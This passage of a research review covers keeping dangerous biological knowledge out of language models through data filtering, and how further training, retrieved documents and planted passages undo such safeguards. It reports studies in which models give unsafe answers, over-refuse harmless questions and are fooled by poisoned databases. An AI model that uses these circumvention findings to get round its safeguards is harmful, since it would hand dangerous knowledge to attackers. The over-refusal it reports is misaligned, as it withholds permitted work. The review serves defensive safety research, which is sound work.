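The operator of a hosted model can use all these filters together. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model with a different database and no filters on queries, passages or answers. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but a few hundred steps of further training can undo this. Researchers working on public models have therefore turned to filtering the training data, which the developer does before releasing the weights.

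### Keeping a subject out of the weights

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning about biological threats. They used Llama 3.3 70B to list the key terms in 24,453 scientific documents related to the subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. Their strongest filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training data and 9.36 percent of those in a final phase with more specialised text. In another version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase, and those classified as harmless were kept, so the filter removed only 4.96 percent of that phase's documents. The classifier added less than 1 percent to the computation used in training.

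O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts related to biological threats. A model can get 46 percent of these questions right by always choosing the longest answer. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. In that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of general ability on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

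Researchers tested how durable this ignorance was by training the filtered models further on 305 million tokens about the removed subject. Filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as safeguards added after training. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a finished model to scramble its internal values when it processes harmful text.

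O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing if someone already had suitable text to train on. Getting that text may be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make and cover only relatively harmless material.

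Maiwald and colleagues tested a case in which the removed data is easy to get. They trained models to predict missing parts of protein sequences, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. These models did worse than unfiltered ones on viral proteins and about as well on others, and the gap grew with model size. But the viral sequences came from a public collection, and further training on them restored almost all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this took only about $80 of computing. Filtering the training data therefore offers lasting protection only if the removed material is hard to find elsewhere.

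Other follow-ups have used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with a 30th of the computation. Both methods worked better on larger models.

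Rathi and Radford also found that a model with little knowledge of a subject can learn to refuse questions about it. After token filtering, their model learned to refuse medical questions while still answering ordinary ones, but after document filtering it refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added a second measure to document filtering. At regular intervals during training, the weights were adjusted to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. Glarou and Jaggi then counted how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one. For models with about a billion weights, this took 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million with the added measure. That is a twentyfold improvement, but the larger figure is still only about 0.01 percent of the text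 used to train the model.

These figures aren't comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the models predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured correct answers. The model with the added measure still lagged on medical questions after it had caught up at predicting medical papers.

### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

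The main limit of filtering the training data is that a model can still use the missing information when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were hard for non-experts to answer from memory but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract in the prompt. Filtering had preserved their general ability to find an answer in a passage, which retrieval in context relies on.

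Circuit breaking worked better here because it stopped models from answering even when the abstract contained the answer. It also worked when combined with filtering. But none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who combined further training with retrieved text.

O'Brien and colleagues add that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use the same tool without a model, so the model probably contributes little. This is convincing when a single abstract answers the question, but less so when the task involves finding, comparing and explaining dozens of papers, which current models do much faster than a novice could. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous ability from just a few examples supplied by a search tool. A survey of interpretability and safety methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside*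 (2026), also lists online retrieval as a limit on what filtering during training can guarantee.

### Unsafe answers from safe documents

Retrieval can make a model less safe even when the database contains harmless documents. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) had 11 models answer 5,592 harmful questions, first without retrieval and then with five paragraphs from English Wikipedia. An automatic judge decided which answers were unsafe. With retrieval, Llama 3 8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 9.2 percent. The share changed markedly for eight of the 11 models, and it rose for most of those eight.

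Harmful documents explain only part of this increase. An and colleagues used two automatic judges to check the retrieved paragraphs and found that only 5.3 percent of the sets contained a harmful answer. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for some of the models:

| Model | Without retrieval | With safe documents | With a harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
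| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |

A harmful document made an unsafe answer about four times as likely from Llama 3 8B, but such documents were rare:

0.947 × 7.9 + 0.053 × 31.5 = 7.5 + 1.7 = 9.2 percent

More than four-fifths of its unsafe answers therefore came from safe documents. Replacing every harmful document with a safe one would have reduced the total only from 9.2 to about 7.9 percent.

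An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose, such as turning a passage about how police track vehicles into advice on avoiding the police. In other cases it added dangerous information from its own weights, although the prompt told it to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, carries over poorly to prompts that ask for a summary of sources.

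Gemma 7B seemed to become slightly safer with safe documents only because it was bad at using them. It refused 22 percent of a set of harmless questions even though the retrieved text contained the answer.

An and colleagues changed the instructions along with the documents, so the instruction to answer from sources may have caused some of the increase. They also didn't test the harmful questions with irrelevant documents, which would have shown whether the subject of the documents mattered.

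Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, made that comparison. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write harmful questions from Wikipedia articles and put 346 of them to five open models under four conditions: with no documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, and with random documents. They chose the documents themselves, so a poor search couldn't make a model look safe. The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer to a harmful question:

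| Model | No documents (percent) | A document with the answer (percent) | Same topic, no answer (percent) | Random documents (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

A correct answer isn't always harmful, since it may only describe a historical event, so Indira Saravanan and Fraser also used three automatic judges and counted an answer as unsafe if at least two flagged it. By this measure too, every model was least safe when a document contained the answer and safest with random documents.

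When the models were given random documents and asked for something harmful, they often replied that the documents didn't contain the information, whereas without documents they would have refused because the request was harmful. The low figures for random documents therefore don't show that the models were more careful. A model that declines for lack of information will probably answer once a search finds it.

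In both experiments, a safety test without retrieval didn't reliably predict how a model behaved with it. Models that were safer without retrieval tended to be safer with it, but there were exceptions. Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents and the least safe with documents that contained the answer or covered its topic. An and colleagues found that most prompts designed to get past Llama 3 8B's safeguards without retrieval failed when retrieval was on.

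The two experiments gave conflicting results on harmless documents. An and colleagues found that harmless documents made most models less safe, including Llama 3 8B. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that they made only Qwen clearly less safe and Phi-4 slightly less safe, while the other three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, were about as safe as without documents or safer. When Qwen received documents on the right topic, it sometimes responded that they lacked the answer and then supplied one from its weights, much as An and colleagues had described.

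Different definitions of a safe document may explain some of the conflict. An and colleagues called a document safe unless both of their judges flagged it, so some of their safe documents may have contained part of a harmful answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser removed the document with the answer. Their three judges agreed only moderately about which answers were unsafe, so small differences between the experiments may also come from the judging.

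Neither experiment included the largest current models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their questions would have violated the providers' terms of service.

### Cleaning the database

RETRO's developers suggested filtering out passages that provoke toxic output. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this idea with their 1.5-billion-weight reproduction of RETRO. They gave it openings that might lead to toxic text and estimated how often it produced some. A model without retrieval produced toxic text for 37 percent of the openings. RETRO did so for 39 to 40 percent when its database was its training text, and for 35 percent when it was Wikipedia.

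The passages from the training text were on average more toxic than what the model wrote, and the passages from Wikipedia were less so. The model also tended to retrieve toxic passages for toxic openings. The choice of database therefore made a small difference in the expected direction. Even with Wikipedia as the database, the model produced toxic text for more than 70 percent of the toxic openings.

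Filtering the retrieved passages helped even less. Wang and colleagues fetched up to ten passages and kept the two least toxic, but this worked no better than using the two closest matches. They suspect that the additional passages were less relevant, so the model attended to them less. They ran these tests only on plain RETRO. RETRO++ puts the best passage in the prompt and might respond more strongly to a change of database.

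Filtering the training data doesn't reliably prevent toxic language either. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and found them no more consistently resistant to corruption than unfiltered models. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get from only a few documents. A model can learn to be rude or to go along with harmful requests from many kinds of text, because these tendencies don't depend on any particular fact.

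### Planted text

Even after a database has been filtered, an attacker who can add documents to it, or publish web pages that it will later include, can plant false answers to particular questions. In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), the attack planted 500 documents, aimed at 100 questions, in a database of 2.68 million passages. The planted documents were about 0.02 percent of the database, but without any defence the attack succeeded for 79 percent of the questions.

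The share of the database that is planted matters little because the model reads only a handful of passages for each question. A planted document competes only with the genuine passages on its own topic. A trillion-token database is therefore not much safer than a small one, except on topics where it adds many good sources. It may be easier to attack, because nobody can check who wrote all its documents.

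A defence can look strong until attackers adapt to it. *TriShieldRAG* combines three layers of checks, which reduced the attack success rate from 79 to 1 percent. But when an attacker adapted to the checks, 62 percent of attacks succeeded, slightly more than the 56 percent that succeeded with no defence. Several of the checks compared the retrieved passages with one another, so they tended to fail together. *RAGSentinel* (2026) points to a related problem with defences that rely only on a passage's text, which the attacker writes and can make fluent, relevant and plausible.

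*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) limits the influence of each passage instead of trying to recognise the false ones. The system divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and then combines the answers. If it splits ten passages into five pairs, two planted passages can affect at most two of the five answers, and the other three still form a majority if they agree. But the model can't combine facts from passages in different groups.

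This kind of protection works only while planted passages are a minority of what the search returns. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which also combines results from several subsets of the passages, limits planted texts in its default test to a fifth of the retrieved passages. If the search returns eight passages, that allows one planted text, rounding down. An operator can make larger attacks harder by controlling who may add documents, which is practical for a hospital's or company's own database but not for one collected from the open web.

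### Restricting the database instead of the model

A model's ability to use knowledge it never learned in training can also be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could host a filtered model and let only trusted users search a database of dual-use knowledge. A vaccine researcher and an anonymous user would use the same weights, but only the researcher's questions would reach the restricted documents. The company could grant or withdraw access without retraining the model. An anonymous user who got past the model's refusals would find little dangerous knowledge in the weights.

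Developers could also keep dangerous knowledge in the weights and restrict who can use it. Rathi and Radford propose offering the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one, which the developer could make by training the filtered model further on the missing text. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need separate models. It adds a small module of weights for each sensitive subject, and what the network learns from text on that subject goes mainly into that module. Switching off a module removes most of the model's ability in its subject.

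Roland and colleagues tested this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language that stood in for private code. With a module switched off, the model performed much like one trained without that subject. It also resisted retraining about as well, though the test allowed an attacker only about half a million tokens. One training run could serve five kinds of user who would otherwise each need a separate model.

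A module may hold skills as well as facts, while a database only provides text for the model to read. But an operator can inspect a database and restrict individual documents. Both approaches depend on the operator keeping the restricted part private, so a developer who publishes the weights would have to delete the sensitive modules first.

Even in a hosted system, closing one database isn't enough, because users can paste documents into the prompt and many deployed models can search the web. The operator would have to filter these sources too, or circuit-break the model so that it doesn't use dangerous text from any source. Circuit-breaking would also affect trusted users, unless they had a separate model.

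The idea is much weaker for a model with public weights, because users can connect it to any database. MassiveDS, which includes many scientific papers, is already public. A developer who keeps its own database private therefore withholds only what people can't find elsewhere. That is almost nothing for textbook knowledge, but it could be substantial for unpublished results or for a carefully selected and organised collection that would take experts a lot of time and money to put together.

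A collection like that would also be worth stealing. An attacker who stole the database could read it or connect it to almost any model and use it at once, whereas an attacker with only a filtered model would need suitable text and further training to restore the missing knowledge in its weights.

How much protection a filtered model offers also depends on whether retrieved documents can substitute for training. The open-book questions in *Deep Ignorance* don't settle this, because O'Brien and colleagues designed them to be trivial for anyone with the right abstract. Harder work may require background knowledge that a few passages can't supply. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, retrieval helped weak models answer trivia questions, but they still scored near chance on medical exams. A filtered model might be similarly limited in the subject removed from its training data, even with a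 good database. Testing this would require giving filtered and unfiltered models the same documents and comparing them on problems that take expertise to solve.
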